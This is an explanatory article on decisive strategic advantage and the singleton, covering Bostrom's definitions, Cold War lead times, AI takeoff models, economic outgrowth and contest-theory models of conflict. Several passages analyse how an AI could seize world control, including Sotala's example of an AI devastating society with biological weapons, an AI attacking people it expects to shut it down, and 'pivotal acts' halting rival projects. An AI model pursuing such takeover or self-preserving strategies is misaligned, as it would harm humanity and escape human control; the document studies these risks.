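# Decisive strategic advantage and the singleton: theory, history and the Baruch Plan

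## What are a decisive strategic advantage and a singleton?

A decisive strategic advantage is enough superiority over all rivals combined to dominate the world completely. A singleton is a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent threats to its supremacy. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at the University of Oxford, introduced both terms. Most people who use them today write about artificial intelligence, because some expect the first state or company with superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly all cognitive tasks) to reach such a position. The ideas also apply to older technologies. Between 1945 and 1949, only the United States had atomic bombs. In 1946 it proposed, in the Baruch Plan, to put atomic energy under an international authority, but the Soviet Union refused. People who debate whether one power could become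 dominant, and whether its rivals would let it, often discuss those years.

No state or institution holds such a position now. Scholars of international relations call the world of states an anarchy, meaning that no authority above the states can enforce agreements between them. States still trade, sign treaties and mostly keep them, so anarchy in this sense is not chaos. But when a state breaks a treaty, the others have to decide for themselves how to respond. A singleton would end this anarchy, though not always by setting up a government.

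### What counts as a singleton

Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, took the word from set theory, where a singleton is a set with only one member. In his account, the agency at the top can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy. It can also exert effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A singleton must have no rivals within reach, so a government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies existed nearby. But several singletons could exist in the universe if they were too far apart to affect one another.

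The agency can take very different forms. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine, if no other entity were strong enough to threaten the machine or thwart its plans. Bostrom also allows for singletons with nobody in charge. If all sufficiently advanced cultures came to hold the same basic values, he would count those values, together with everyone who holds them, as one agency.

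His other example of this kind is a moral code that enforces itself. Such a code might tell its followers to treat each other better than outsiders. Once enough people follow it, and can check who else does, outsiders gain by joining, and the code spreads until everyone has adopted it. It amounts to a singleton if it prescribes enough to produce coordinated, goal-directed behaviour across world society. According to the entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, humanity has to behave roughly like a coherent agent. Neither source gives a threshold. Diplomatic immunity is nearly universal and largely enforces itself, since every state wants its own envoys safe, but it covers far too little to make a singleton, because states remain free to fight about everything else.

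A singleton need not control everything. Bostrom compares it to a liberal democracy, which contains many people and organisations pursuing their own ends. A machine singleton might control only a few background conditions, such as security, and be almost undetectable in daily life. An ordinary world government is therefore only one of many types of singleton.

### What makes an advantage decisive

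Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) defines a decisive strategic advantage as "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination", as quoted by a participant in the reading-group discussion under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014). The definition includes "other advantages", so allies, money or geography may count as much as technology.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a paper on how the United States could reassure its adversaries about powerful AI, uses a stricter definition from a forthcoming manuscript by Coates. The holder of a decisive strategic advantage must be able to secure the outcomes it prefers "across all levers of power" and to keep that position indefinitely. A state that could win any war but could not get its way in trade or diplomacy would not qualify.

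Coates thinks sole possession of powerful AI is unlikely to meet the standard, and the main obstacle is retaliation. Nuclear powers try to maintain a second-strike capability, meaning forces that can survive an attack and still hit back. The Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) explains that when two enemies both have this capability, the near-certainty of devastating retaliation deters each from a large-scale nuclear attack. Pimpale concludes in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* that any decisive advantage has to defeat this deterrent. It could leave the victim's leaders unable or unwilling to order a counterattack, destroy the weapons they would use, or protect the attacker so well that the counterattack did little damage.

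These definitions leave five questions open. Different answers to them may be the only reason two people disagree about whether a decisive strategic advantage is possible.

One question is whether the holder must be stronger than each rival or than all of them combined. "World domination" suggests all combined. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) suggests the same when it describes military and economic dominance over "the rest of the world". The difference is large because of balancing, in which states arm or ally against a state that threatens to dominate. Suppose, very crudely, that a leader has 30 units of strength and five rivals have 14 each. The leader is more than twice as strong as any one rival, but the five together have 70, so it has a decisive advantage only if they cannot combine.

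Whether an advantage is decisive also depends on how far behind the competitors are. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that would have been enough to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Similarly, according to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a very advanced AI could plausibly be decisive against competitors who had only current systems, but not against competitors slightly behind the leader.

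Destroying rivals is different from ruling them. The United States and Russia can each devastate the other, but neither can dictate to the other. According to the EA Forum, domination may be a much higher bar than destruction, since it perhaps requires safety from every existing and future attack. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, coined the term "major strategic advantage" for the lower bar, meaning an advantage large enough to pose a catastrophic risk to human society. He had in mind cases such as an AI that acts too early and kills hundreds of millions of people without taking over. However, ruling need not mean keeping one's subjects alive. LessWrong's *Singleton*, an entry on a forum about rationality and AI, notes that a singleton might obliterate civilisation on coming to power. An agent that destroyed everyone else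 would be supreme by default, but only if it survived.

Writers also disagree about how long the advantage must last. Bostrom's 2014 wording sets no minimum, whereas Coates requires permanence. Patell and Guest adopt Coates's definition but later discuss adversaries who believe that an American decisive advantage "would only be temporary". Under that definition, a temporary advantage would not be decisive. It seems better to define the advantage as the ability to dominate and to treat permanence as something the holder may or may not achieve with it. A brief superiority can be enough if the holder uses it to stop others from catching up, a possibility Bostrom raised in 2005. Pimpale makes this part of his definition, which requires the holder to be able to halt every other actor's development of stronger technology while continuing its own.

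Pimpale adds "plausible political will", a condition that Bostrom deliberately left out. His example is a biological weapon that kills 99 per cent of humanity and spares a chosen few. He argues that a terrorist group might accept that outcome but a democracy never would, so the weapon would give only the terrorist group a decisive advantage. A remark in *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, a LessWrong discussion, makes the similar point that what counts as decisive depends on one's values.

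This view has some merit, since a weapon that ruined everything its owner cared about would be a poor tool for domination. But willingness can change quickly. Patell and Guest, who distinguish the advantage from "trampling" (using it to undermine another country's survival), point out that officials leave office and that those who remain may grow more aggressive as dominance comes within reach. A rival therefore cannot rely on present intentions to judge whether it is safe. Including intent in the definition would also exclude an actor that had the means to dominate but declined to use them. It is clearer to ask about capability and intent separately, and to count unbearable harm to the holder as a limit on capability.

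### Hegemony, empire and weapons monopoly

A decisive strategic advantage is more than hegemony, in which one state is far stronger than the others and leads them without ruling them. The United States was a hegemon after the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, but it could not stop North Korea from testing a nuclear weapon in 2006.

Empires rule only within their borders. In the discussion of Bostrom's book under Grace's post, one participant offered the Spanish conquests in the Americas as a case of decisive advantage, arguing that a few hundred men had twice overthrown a large empire. Others replied that the conquests owed much to European diseases and that local rebels had joined the Spaniards in large numbers. Whatever the cause, Spain conquered the Aztecs and the Incas but never France or the Ottoman Empire.

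A weapons monopoly is narrower still, because it concerns who has a weapon, not what the weapon can achieve. For centuries the Byzantine Empire guarded the recipe for Greek fire, an incendiary it used to great effect at sea, but it still lost most of its territory.

### A capability and an outcome

A decisive strategic advantage is a capability that an actor has, whereas a singleton is an outcome for the world as a whole. Either can exist without the other.

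An actor with a decisive strategic advantage may not use it. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, a magazine retelling of a chapter of Bostrom's book, gives several reasons why human organisations might hold back. States are reluctant to risk what they have for a chance of gaining more. A movement that seizes power may split, with one faction turning on another. The attack may also take more lives, use more money and lose more public support than its leaders can bear. On this argument, an AI system might have none of these inhibitions, so it could form a singleton using a capability that humans would leave unused. The argument assumes a single AI with settled aims and little fear of loss, and an AI built differently might be as cautious as any government.

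A singleton may also arise by agreement, without any actor first being able to impose one. Bostrom expected support for a singleton to grow if global problems became more pressing and nothing less could solve them. Catastrophe could speed this up. The League of Nations and the United Nations, which he calls the most ambitious attempts so far at limited world government, both followed world wars. Pimpale describes an intermediate case, an enforceable treaty that creates a joint AI project modeled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, and strongly punishes countries that defect. The agreement itself would then give the countries leading the project a collective decisive advantage. A singleton formed by agreement would still need enough power to fend off challengers, but no member would need that power at the start. If values converge, there may be no challengers left.

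Bostrom thought it more likely than not that life originating on Earth would eventually form a singleton, a claim he called the singleton hypothesis. His historical evidence was the long growth of political units from hunter-gatherer bands through chiefdoms and city-states to nation states and international organisations. This trend holds over thousands of years, but it is weak evidence that the world will end up with only one such unit. The United Nations had 51 members at its founding and has 193 today, largely because empires broke up. Bostrom also saw better surveillance as helping a singleton to form and wider use of cryptography as making a centralised one harder to establish.

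### Benefits and dangers

Bostrom's case for a singleton rests on global coordination problems, in which everyone would be better off if all behaved differently, but nobody can bring that about alone. In an arms race, two states may both prefer that neither arms. With no authority above them, neither can hold the other to a promise, so both arm, and both are worse off even if war never comes. An authority over both could enforce the promise. Bostrom's other examples include a race to colonise space that would burn up resources all could have shared, and evolutionary pressures that might lead to dystopia if nobody could redirect them. He also lists the danger that one state or group gains a decisive technological advantage and uses it against everyone else. He suggests that a singleton created in advance could share the benefits more equally than one that emerged from one side's victory.

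Bostrom's later paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* considers whether there is a level of technology at which civilisation would almost certainly be devastated. Biological tools might become so simple that anyone with basic training could kill millions, or new weapons might give a decisive advantage to whoever strikes first. If such technologies are coming, a single failure of coordination could be devastating. Yet states have solved some global problems without a singleton. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, they phased out most of the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer without a world authority to compel them. The case for a singleton is therefore strongest where one cheat could do irreparable harm, and much weaker where states have time to notice cheating and respond.

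Bostrom also raises an objection to a singleton: "All the eggs are in one basket." A state that adopts a ruinous economic system may fall behind its competitors, and other states may invade or intervene. Some of its people can leave, foreign technology filters in, and the example of a more prosperous neighbour may inspire reform or revolution. A bad singleton would face none of these corrections, because nothing would exist outside it. Surveillance and mind control might also prevent correction from inside, and Bostrom thought the singleton could then be perpetually stable. A good singleton might protect itself by preserving a variety of societies within its domain, but this safeguard depends on the singleton's goodwill, since a tyrannical one would have every reason to abolish it.

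Trying to create a singleton could also be dangerous. Bostrom warned of the harm if one nation tried to do it by force while others still had significant power, and said that trying to prevent a singleton could be harmful and risky too. Zweibelson (2023), an American military strategist, describes a "singleton paradox" in which an AI singleton might free humanity from war or set off a catastrophic war between those who had one and those still trying to build their own. By Bostrom's definition, a power whose enemies could still fight such a war with some hope of winning would not yet be a singleton, and those enemies would have reason to act before its lead became decisive.

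## How could a lead become decisive, and then permanent?

The value of a lead depends on how fast the technology is improving. A six-month lead matters little if everyone needs decades to finish, but it could decide the contest if the leader needs only a week. Bostrom bases the fifth chapter of *Superintelligence* on this comparison.

### Lead time and the speed of progress

The chapter asks whether a single AI project could get far enough ahead to dictate the future. Part of the answer is lead time, which is how long a follower needs to reach the leader's present capability. According to Katja Grace's summary, the leaders of past technology races were between a few months and a few years ahead. Some well-known Cold War races show gaps of roughly this size, or smaller:

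| Achievement | First | Second | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb test | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 4 years |
| Fusion device test | United States, November 1952 | Soviet Union, August 1953 | 9 months |
| Satellite in orbit | Soviet Union, October 1957 | United States, January 1958 | 4 months |
| Person in space | Soviet Union, April 1961 | United States, May 1961 | 3 weeks |

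The gap between the first American and Soviet hydrogen bombs depends on what counts as catching up. The Soviet device of 1953 got most of its energy from fission, and the Soviet Union did not test a design comparable to the American one until 1955.

Bostrom compares lead time with the length of the takeoff, the period in which an AI goes from roughly human ability to superintelligence. Suppose the nearest rival is six months behind. If takeoff lasts a week, the leader will finish long before the rival begins. If it lasts ten years, their takeoffs will overlap for nine and a half years, probably alongside those of several other projects. Even then, Bostrom notes, if progress accelerates during takeoff, a project that starts only slightly late may still be far behind when the leader reaches superintelligence.

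The advantage a one-year lead gives depends on how fast capability grows. The leader is twice as capable as its follower if capability doubles every year, and 4,096 times as capable if it doubles every month, because a year then contains twelve doublings. Growth is exponential in both cases, so the ratio stays the same as long as the follower remains a year behind.

When the growth rate rises over time, the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's grows even if the lag between them stays the same. Take the formula Y = 1/(T − t), where Y is capability, t is time in years and T is the moment at which the formula reaches infinity. Let T be 10 for the leader and 11 for the follower, so the follower is always exactly one year behind. At t = 0 the leader has 1/10 and the follower 1/11, a ratio of 1.1. At t = 9 they have 1 and 1/2, a ratio of 2. At t = 9.9 the ratio is 11. Real capabilities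 will presumably not become infinite, so the formula can describe only the period before T.

These ratios also depend on the scale, so they matter less than what the leader can do with its advantage. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord gives the example of chess, where Elo ratings are logarithms of an underlying measure of strength. The same progress looks linear on one scale and exponential on the other. A leader with 4,096 times the capability on one scale would be only 12 points ahead on a scale that added a point for each doubling.

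### Why growth might accelerate

AI progress might accelerate because AI systems can help with the research that produces better ones. A common model of this feedback is dA/dt = kA^r, where A is capability, k is a constant and r determines how strongly present capability speeds up further progress. Capability grows exponentially if r is 1, but if r is greater than 1, it approaches infinity at a finite date, as in the example above, where r is 2.

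In one version that Ord discusses, A is the efficiency with which AI researchers use a fixed stock of computers, and r equals 1 + λ − β. Here λ reflects how much extra researchers speed up the work, after accounting for duplicated effort, and β reflects how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Growth accelerates only if λ is greater than β.

Ord objects that this model treats feedback as continuous, whereas an AI has to design, build and test its successor before the successor can contribute. He calls the time this takes the generation time. If it never falls below some minimum, only finitely many generations fit into any finite period, so capability cannot become infinite within that period, however much each generation improves. In 1985 Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of AI theory, described a scenario in which the generation time shrinks without limit. Researchers run as software on computers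 whose speed they improve. The first doubling of speed takes two years, the next takes one year, the next six months, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Ord doubts that real generation times can keep shrinking in this way. Rewriting the software around a model takes seconds, but improving its training takes months, and developing a new method of making chips can take decades.

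Ord thinks it plausible that growth would speed up as AI took over the research, settle into a much faster exponential, and then level off. That could still separate a leader from its rivals, and Ord expects self-improvement to widen the gap with a rival a few months behind. Suppose growth is 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next, 30 per cent in the next, and so on. By Ord's formula, capability then rises as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, and never becomes infinite. After six months the leader would be about 6 times as capable as a follower on the same path six months behind. After twelve months it would be about 220 times as capable.

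The ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's would stop rising once both were growing at the same steady rate, and would fall as the leader approached a ceiling while the follower kept improving. A lead gained through self-improvement may therefore peak and then shrink, giving its holder limited time to use it.

It would be hard to predict how far this process would go. Ord shows that growth over a limited period cannot establish whether an explosion will follow, because later returns may be better or worse. The effect on the wider economy is also uncertain. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) reviews nine counterarguments, including regulation and production bottlenecks. It finds explosive growth plausible if AI can broadly replace human labour, but concludes that high confidence is unwarranted.

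### Could slower progress be enough?

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in a guest contribution to Grace's post that AI would have to be an unusual technology to give a small group a decisive advantage. New technologies normally spread. A small group that keeps a discovery to itself still does further research more slowly than everyone else combined, and it usually gains more by selling the discovery.

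Christiano estimated that a team with a budget of a billion dollars would need roughly a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. Its output would then be worth about $10 trillion, still a modest fraction of the world economy. A larger project, with a budget of $100 billion, would need only a hundredfold rise.

A reader replied that a project does not need to outweigh the whole economy if it can defeat a few armies or steal what others produce. Christiano answered that the project would have to be better at theft than the rest of the world, and that a dominant firm was more likely to have its assets confiscated than to rob everyone else. He did allow that the value of resources could change suddenly. If AI research capacity became the most valuable thing in the world, a company's share of the world's resources might jump from 0.01 per cent to 90 per cent.

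Sotala's *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)* (2016) challenged a different assumption, that an AI must be better than humans at nearly everything to gain a decisive advantage. It argued that a relatively small edge in one crucial skill might be enough, especially where attack is easier than defence because the defender has to stop every attack. In its example, an AI that is strong in biological warfare and moderately good at logistics devastates human society, then uses automated factories to rebuild. The AI needs both abilities, because the attack would cut off its electricity if it still relied on human-run power plants.

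This argument better supports the claim that destroying is easy than the claim that ruling is easy, and the defenders would presumably have their own AI. But it shows that a single measure of general capability can miss the advantage that matters. The wiki page *Soft-hard takeoff* quotes a related point about human groups from Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology. He found it extremely implausible that humanity would face high-level AI before some capable, well-resourced group had AI that could be decisive in its hands.

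Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, accepted Christiano's expectation of a future like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. But he put the chance that a single project could gain a decisive advantage at 30 per cent or more. He based this estimate on military history in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019). He claimed that several times in the last 300 years, one state could have conquered the entire world as it had been 30 years earlier. The best fleets of 1850, for instance, were obsolete by 1860. If progress runs 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be worth as much as a 30-year lead was then.

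No country got 30 years ahead during the Industrial Revolution. Britain tried to keep its machinery secret, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out designs and expertise. Kokotajlo argued that one AI project would leak much less than a whole economy, and that spying would not speed up as much as research. In his model, every project can use public discoveries, but each hoards some of its own. The project with the largest hoard makes discoveries fastest, so its hoard keeps growing even though the rest of the world discovers more in total.

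Some of his figures are too high. He imagined a one-year lead shrinking to six months and equated those six months with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution. At 10 to 100 times the speed of the Industrial Revolution, six months equals only 5 to 50 years, and much of that range falls short of the 30 years he thought sufficient.

In a later review of the post, he acknowledged that he had made a more serious mistake by confusing a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose a project has 90 ideas that its rival lacks. If the rival finds 30 new ideas a year, it is three years behind. If research everywhere becomes ten times faster, the rival is only about four months behind, even though the leader still has 90 ideas it lacks. Where most new ideas are public, the leader's own discoveries will probably not grow fast enough to offset this. He gave up the original argument but still thought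 a decisive advantage was possible, for example if a single corporation did 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research.

How much the correction matters depends on whether power comes from the number of secret ideas or from the time a rival needs to find them. If 90 ideas are enough to win a war, the rival's ability to find them in four months helps only if the war lasts that long. The leader must also turn its ideas into weapons. Pimpale's essay *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* points out that a new weapon may need physical experiments and large amounts of power, and that armed forces may struggle to integrate it. The essay also concludes that a slow takeoff makes a decisive advantage less likely, because several projects may take off together. Christiano agreed with Kokotajlo that a major power could eventually pull far enough ahead to win a war easily. He was much more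 doubtful about a private company, which would have to compete with firms that sold their technology and reinvested the proceeds.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A country might also come to dominate without fighting. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, considers what would happen if AI could do both mental and physical work. Output could then buy more machine labour, which would produce more output. Forethought expects this loop to accelerate growth, although it notes that most economists do not. If growth accelerates, the example of Y = 1/(T − t) applies to whole economies. An economy that starts slightly larger grows slightly faster, and in the simplest model it eventually produces nearly all the world's output.

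Trade changes this result. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if everyone else had the same AI technology and traded freely, the rest of the world would outgrow it. To outgrow the rest, a country therefore needs more than half of world output, either alone or with allies. Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Forethought calculates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 per cent. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

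But no country is self-sufficient. If the United States cut off trade, it would have to rediscover how ASML, a Dutch company, builds its chipmaking machines. Forethought imagines that cutting off trade might temporarily reduce everyone's output to a third of its previous level. If all sides lost the same proportion, their shares of world output would not change, and a country growing fast enough might recover in weeks. That country could also cut off trade gradually, or threaten to do so to negotiate better terms. But the losses might be very unequal, because an economy can stall when it lacks a single essential part.

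Forethought is most uncertain about the spread of technology. A leader has to discover things that followers can copy, and Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for decades by adopting existing technology. Even if American companies had the best AI, most of the world's workers and factories would still be elsewhere. American AI systems might tell German workers how to build advanced robots in German factories, and those robots would then build more. To prevent this, the American government would have to block sales that made its own companies rich. Forethought thinks it more likely that a bloc of allies would block such sales to authoritarian rivals, as an extension of export controls on AI chips, or that a small group would block them after seizing power in a coup.

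A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *could one country outgrow the rest of the world* expects leaks to dwindle once AI systems do the research, because no human would know the important secrets and a human spy could not join a team of AIs in a data centre. On this view, even a small nation could outgrow the rest if it had a long enough head start and nobody attacked it or imposed a very strong embargo. The argument about leaks is more convincing for research than for products, because a rival that obtains a robot or a chip can still take it apart.

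Forethought considers it plausible but unlikely that a single company could outgrow the rest of the world. Suppose a company had a monopoly on the best AI and owned $1 trillion of factories and machines that could reproduce themselves every month. After nine months it would have $512 trillion of them, compared with about $400 trillion in the rest of the world. Forethought originally expected each doubling to take about a year, but later came to think that faster growth was more plausible. It deliberately leaves aside whether other countries would use force to stop a leader from outgrowing them. A country whose share of the world economy was collapsing would have a strong reason to do so.

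### From advantage to singleton

Bostrom thought a superintelligence more likely than a human group to turn a decisive advantage into a singleton.

Attitudes to risk are one reason a state might not gamble its lead on total control. Suppose it controls a quarter of the world's resources and could try to take the rest, but would lose everything if it failed. If it values every unit of resources equally, it should take the gamble whenever the chance of success is above 25 per cent. Most people, though, value their first million more than their tenth. If the value of resources rises with their square root, the state should insist on a chance above 50 per cent. If a quarter of the world already gives its leaders everything they want, no odds justify the gamble. An AI designed to maximise something without limit might never have everything it wants.

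People also refuse to do some things whatever the payoff. A commenter on Grace's post suggested that an AI without moral prohibitions or risk aversion might accept a gamble that a government would refuse, particularly if the prize included the resources of space.

How hard it is to take over depends on what the actor values. Sotala imagines an AI that wants only to calculate digits of pi and might destroy civilisation to remove a possible threat. An AI that cared about the people now alive would need a gentler method, which might require greater ability. Either AI might attack if it expected people to destroy it, even if it were unsure that it could rebuild afterwards.

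Members of a human group must also worry about each other. Forethought imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy, 51 of whom form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. Nothing then prevents 26 of the winners from doing the same to the remaining 25. Anyone who foresees this may refuse to join the original bloc, unless a shared ideology or binding commitment keeps its members together.

An AI might avoid this problem if all its copies had the same goal, but copies do not necessarily form a single actor. Grace notes that a company might sell its system to many organisations, with each copy working for its own buyer. The AI could then be in use everywhere without anyone having taken over.

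Reluctance may also weaken under pressure. Pimpale argues that an actor willing to dominate would want to use the first workable means, because rivals might catch up if it waited. Other actors might use an advantage only to stop dangerous competitors. Kokotajlo suggested that a project with a well-behaved AI might help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised AI projects. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, coined the term "pivotal act" for using such an AI to halt all competing projects. This could create a singleton if it permanently prevented anyone else from building a challenger, even if the AI's makers had no wish to govern the world.

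### What could make dominance last

Small risks add up over long periods. A regime with a 0.1 per cent chance of falling each year has about a 37 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years and almost no chance of lasting ten thousand. To be permanent, it would have to keep reducing the yearly risk.

AI might remove some of the causes that have brought down past regimes. Automated surveillance could read every message and detect a conspiracy while it was still small. If their builders had succeeded in making them loyal, machines would obey orders that soldiers sometimes refuse, such as firing on crowds. AI could also make succession less of a threat to a regime. A ruler's heirs may be incompetent or want something different, but software does not age, and its owner can keep copies and check them for changes. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022)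 that institutions run by advanced AI could pursue a fixed set of goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions, if they began with enough power to defend themselves.

A dominant state would also have to stop others from catching up. Forethought points out that a leader will eventually reach the limits of technology and stop growing, after which its rivals can close the gap. The leader could make its position last by claiming resources in space before then. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so whoever controlled the rest would be far richer than everyone else, even if all had the same technology. If each state claimed space in proportion to its economy, one with 90 per cent of world output would get about 90 per cent of the resources there. States that foresaw this would have strong reason to resist while they still could.

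The most doubtful part of the case for permanence is the assumption that machines would be loyal. Developers have no proven way to ensure that a very capable AI will do what its owner wants, and a ruler who relied on one for security would have little defence if it disobeyed. Improving the system would mean trusting each new version, but leaving it unchanged might make it vulnerable to problems its designers had not foreseen. Identical copies could also share a hidden flaw, so a fault or an intruder that defeated one might defeat them all.

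A commenter on Grace's post argued that a dominant AI could hardly stop another from surviving in a hidden niche or leaving at close to the speed of light. Another commenter replied that the dominant AI would only need to watch the others and keep them too weak to threaten it. This would be easier on one planet than across many star systems, where news of a challenger could take years to arrive.

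## When do models of conflict end with a single winner?

In most models of conflict, one side ends up with everything only if small advantages grow and the weaker sides fail to stop the leader by joining forces. Economists have studied how advantages grow, using formulas that relate fighting effort to success. Economists and political scientists have studied how weaker sides join forces, using game-theory models of alliances.

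### When a small advantage grows

The economist Jack Hirshleifer (1995), in *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, asked how long rivals can go on taking resources from one another when nobody above them regulates the contest. His examples in a later book version of *Anarchy and its breakdown* include struggles between states, gang warfare in Chicago during Prohibition and male elephant seals fighting over females. Each contestant divides its resources between production and fighting. A contest success function, which is a formula that turns the sides' fighting efforts into shares of the prize or chances of winning, then gives the result:

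p₁ = F₁^m / (F₁^m + F₂^m)

Here F₁ and F₂ are the two sides' efforts, p₁ is side 1's share, and m is the decisiveness parameter, which determines how much a larger effort matters. If side 1 makes twice the effort of side 2, it gets 50 per cent of the prize when m is 0, 59 per cent when m is 0.5, 67 per cent when m is 1 and 80 per cent when m is 2. *Contest Functions* (Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya) describes contests with a low m as noisy, because the result is close to a lottery. As m approaches infinity, the side with the larger effort always wins. *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* (Hirshleifer, 1989) notes that Frederick Lanchester's equations of combat, a standard military model, are this limiting case.

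Now suppose the prize is the resources themselves, and the sides fight over them repeatedly. If both devote the same proportion of their resources to fighting, the ratio of their efforts equals the ratio of their resources. Each round therefore raises the resource ratio to the power m. In the table, one side starts with 1.2 times the resources of its rival.

| Round | m = 0.5 | m = 1 | m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
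| Start | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.20 | 1.44 |
| 2 | 1.05 | 1.20 | 2.07 |
| 3 | 1.02 | 1.20 | 4.30 |
| 4 | 1.01 | 1.20 | 18.5 |

The lead grows only when m is above 1. When m is 0.5 the lead almost vanishes, and when m is 2 the leader has about 95 per cent of everything after four rounds.

Hirshleifer concluded that anarchy lasts only if returns to fighting diminish strongly (here, m is below 1) and incomes stay above the minimum that contestants need to survive.

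The conditions are connected, because a higher m makes fighting more worthwhile and leaves less for production. If two equal sides each choose the level of fighting that maximises their long-run income, given what the other does, each spends m/(2 − m) of its resources on fighting. That is a third when m is 0.5, two thirds when m is 0.8, and nearly everything as m approaches 1. If each side has 50 units and needs 20 to survive, it keeps 33 when m is 0.5 but only 17 when m is 0.8. Anarchy therefore breaks down at m = 0.8, even though neither side could have turned a small lead into a large one. The proportion spent on fighting also rises with the number of contestants. When m is 0.5, it is 33 per cent with two equal sides and 47 per cent with ten.

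Anarchy can break down without producing a winner. It may give way to a hierarchy, with one contestant on top, or to what Hirshleifer calls amorphy, in which nobody holds resources long enough to defend them. Fish in the open sea live this way because their food moves around too much for a territory to be worth guarding.

The formula can also represent better technology by multiplying one side's effort by a constant. Suppose m is 0.5 and each unit of the leader's effort counts as ten. The resource ratio then settles at 10 to 1, and the follower survives if an eleventh of the total is enough to live on. When m is 2, a much smaller edge is fatal to the other side. A side that starts with a third of its rival's resources, but whose effort counts double, has 0.44 times as much as its rival after one round, 0.79 times after two, 2.5 times after three and 25 times after four. In a decisive contest,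 better technology can overcome a large initial disadvantage.

All these cases treat p as a share. If p is instead the probability of winning everything, a single war leaves a single winner whatever the value of m. With a resource ratio of 1.2, the stronger side wins 52 per cent of such wars if m is 0.5 and 59 per cent if m is 2. A low m makes the winner hard to predict, but the loser is still eliminated. The argument that low decisiveness preserves anarchy therefore applies to rivals who fight over provinces or markets, and much less to rivals who risk everything in a single war.

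Hirshleifer saw another weakness in the formula. If neither side fights, each gets half, but the slightest effort by one of them would win it everything, so peace can never be stable. He proposed an alternative in which success depends on the difference between the efforts, not their ratio:

p₁ = 1 / (1 + e^(k(F₂ − F₁)))

The parameter k plays the same role as m. A side that makes no effort still keeps a share of the prize, which Hirshleifer thought realistic where there are refuges, information is poor or the victor gets tired. In his example k is 0.04. If both sides value the prize at 100, neither fights. If one values it at 400 and the other at 100, the first puts in about 66 units of effort and the second none. The second still keeps 6.7 per cent of the prize, so the first dominates it without destroying it.

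The choice of formula matters when everyone is growing. If efforts rise from 120 and 100 to 1,200 and 1,000, their ratio stays the same, so the original formula gives the same result. In the difference formula, with k at 0.04, the leader's share rises from 69 per cent to more than 99.9 per cent. Whether a constant percentage lead becomes more dangerous as the world gets richer therefore depends on whether the outcome of fighting is assumed to follow the ratio of efforts or the difference between them, and that assumption needs support from outside the formulas.

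### Why the weaker side may gain ground

The table assumed that both sides fight equally hard for their size. *The Paradox of Power* (Hirshleifer, 1991) argued that the poorer side has reason to fight harder, and that it often improves its relative position by doing so.

In a simple example, two sides have 120 and 80 units. Each divides its units between production and fighting, and the fighting determines how they share everything that both produce. Moving a unit from production to fighting reduces the common output by the same amount whichever side does it. If both sides are putting the same amount into fighting, the move also brings either side the same gain. When m is 1, each side does best by spending 50 units on fighting, which is 42 per cent of the richer side's resources and 63 per cent of the poorer side's. The richer side then produces 70 units and the poorer side 30, but each gets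 50, even though the richer side began with half as much again as its rival.

The poorer side can keep this up only while it has enough to spend. Suppose the richer side starts with 160 and the poorer side with 40. When m, the decisiveness of conflict, is 1, the poorer side puts all 40 into fighting and the richer side spends 49. The richer side's income is then 61 and the poorer side's is 49, a ratio of only about 1.2 to 1, compared with 4 to 1 in starting resources. At m = 4, the richer side spends 61, and the incomes are 84 and 15, a ratio of about 5.5 to 1. Hirshleifer likewise found that the richer side increases its relative advantage only when conflict is sufficiently decisive.

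The same limit applies to the repeated contest when m is 2, so a follower that intends to fight harder has to begin early. If the leader spends 20 per cent of its resources on fighting, the follower can match it at the start by spending 24 per cent. After two rounds the follower would have to spend 41 per cent, after three rounds 86 per cent, and after four it could not match the leader even by spending everything.

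### When the others can combine

With three or more sides, the others may also ally against the leader. Suppose states A, B and C have 120, 100 and 80 units, and m is 2. If each fights for itself over the common pool, A's share rises from 40 per cent to 47 per cent after one round and 60 per cent after two. But if B and C combine their forces, they have 180 units against A's 120, and A's share falls to 31 per cent after one round. Combining helps B and C because 180² is about twice as large as 100² + 80². If m were below 1, one joint force would do worse than two separate ones. A higher m makes a lead grow faster, but it also gives the other states more reason to unite.

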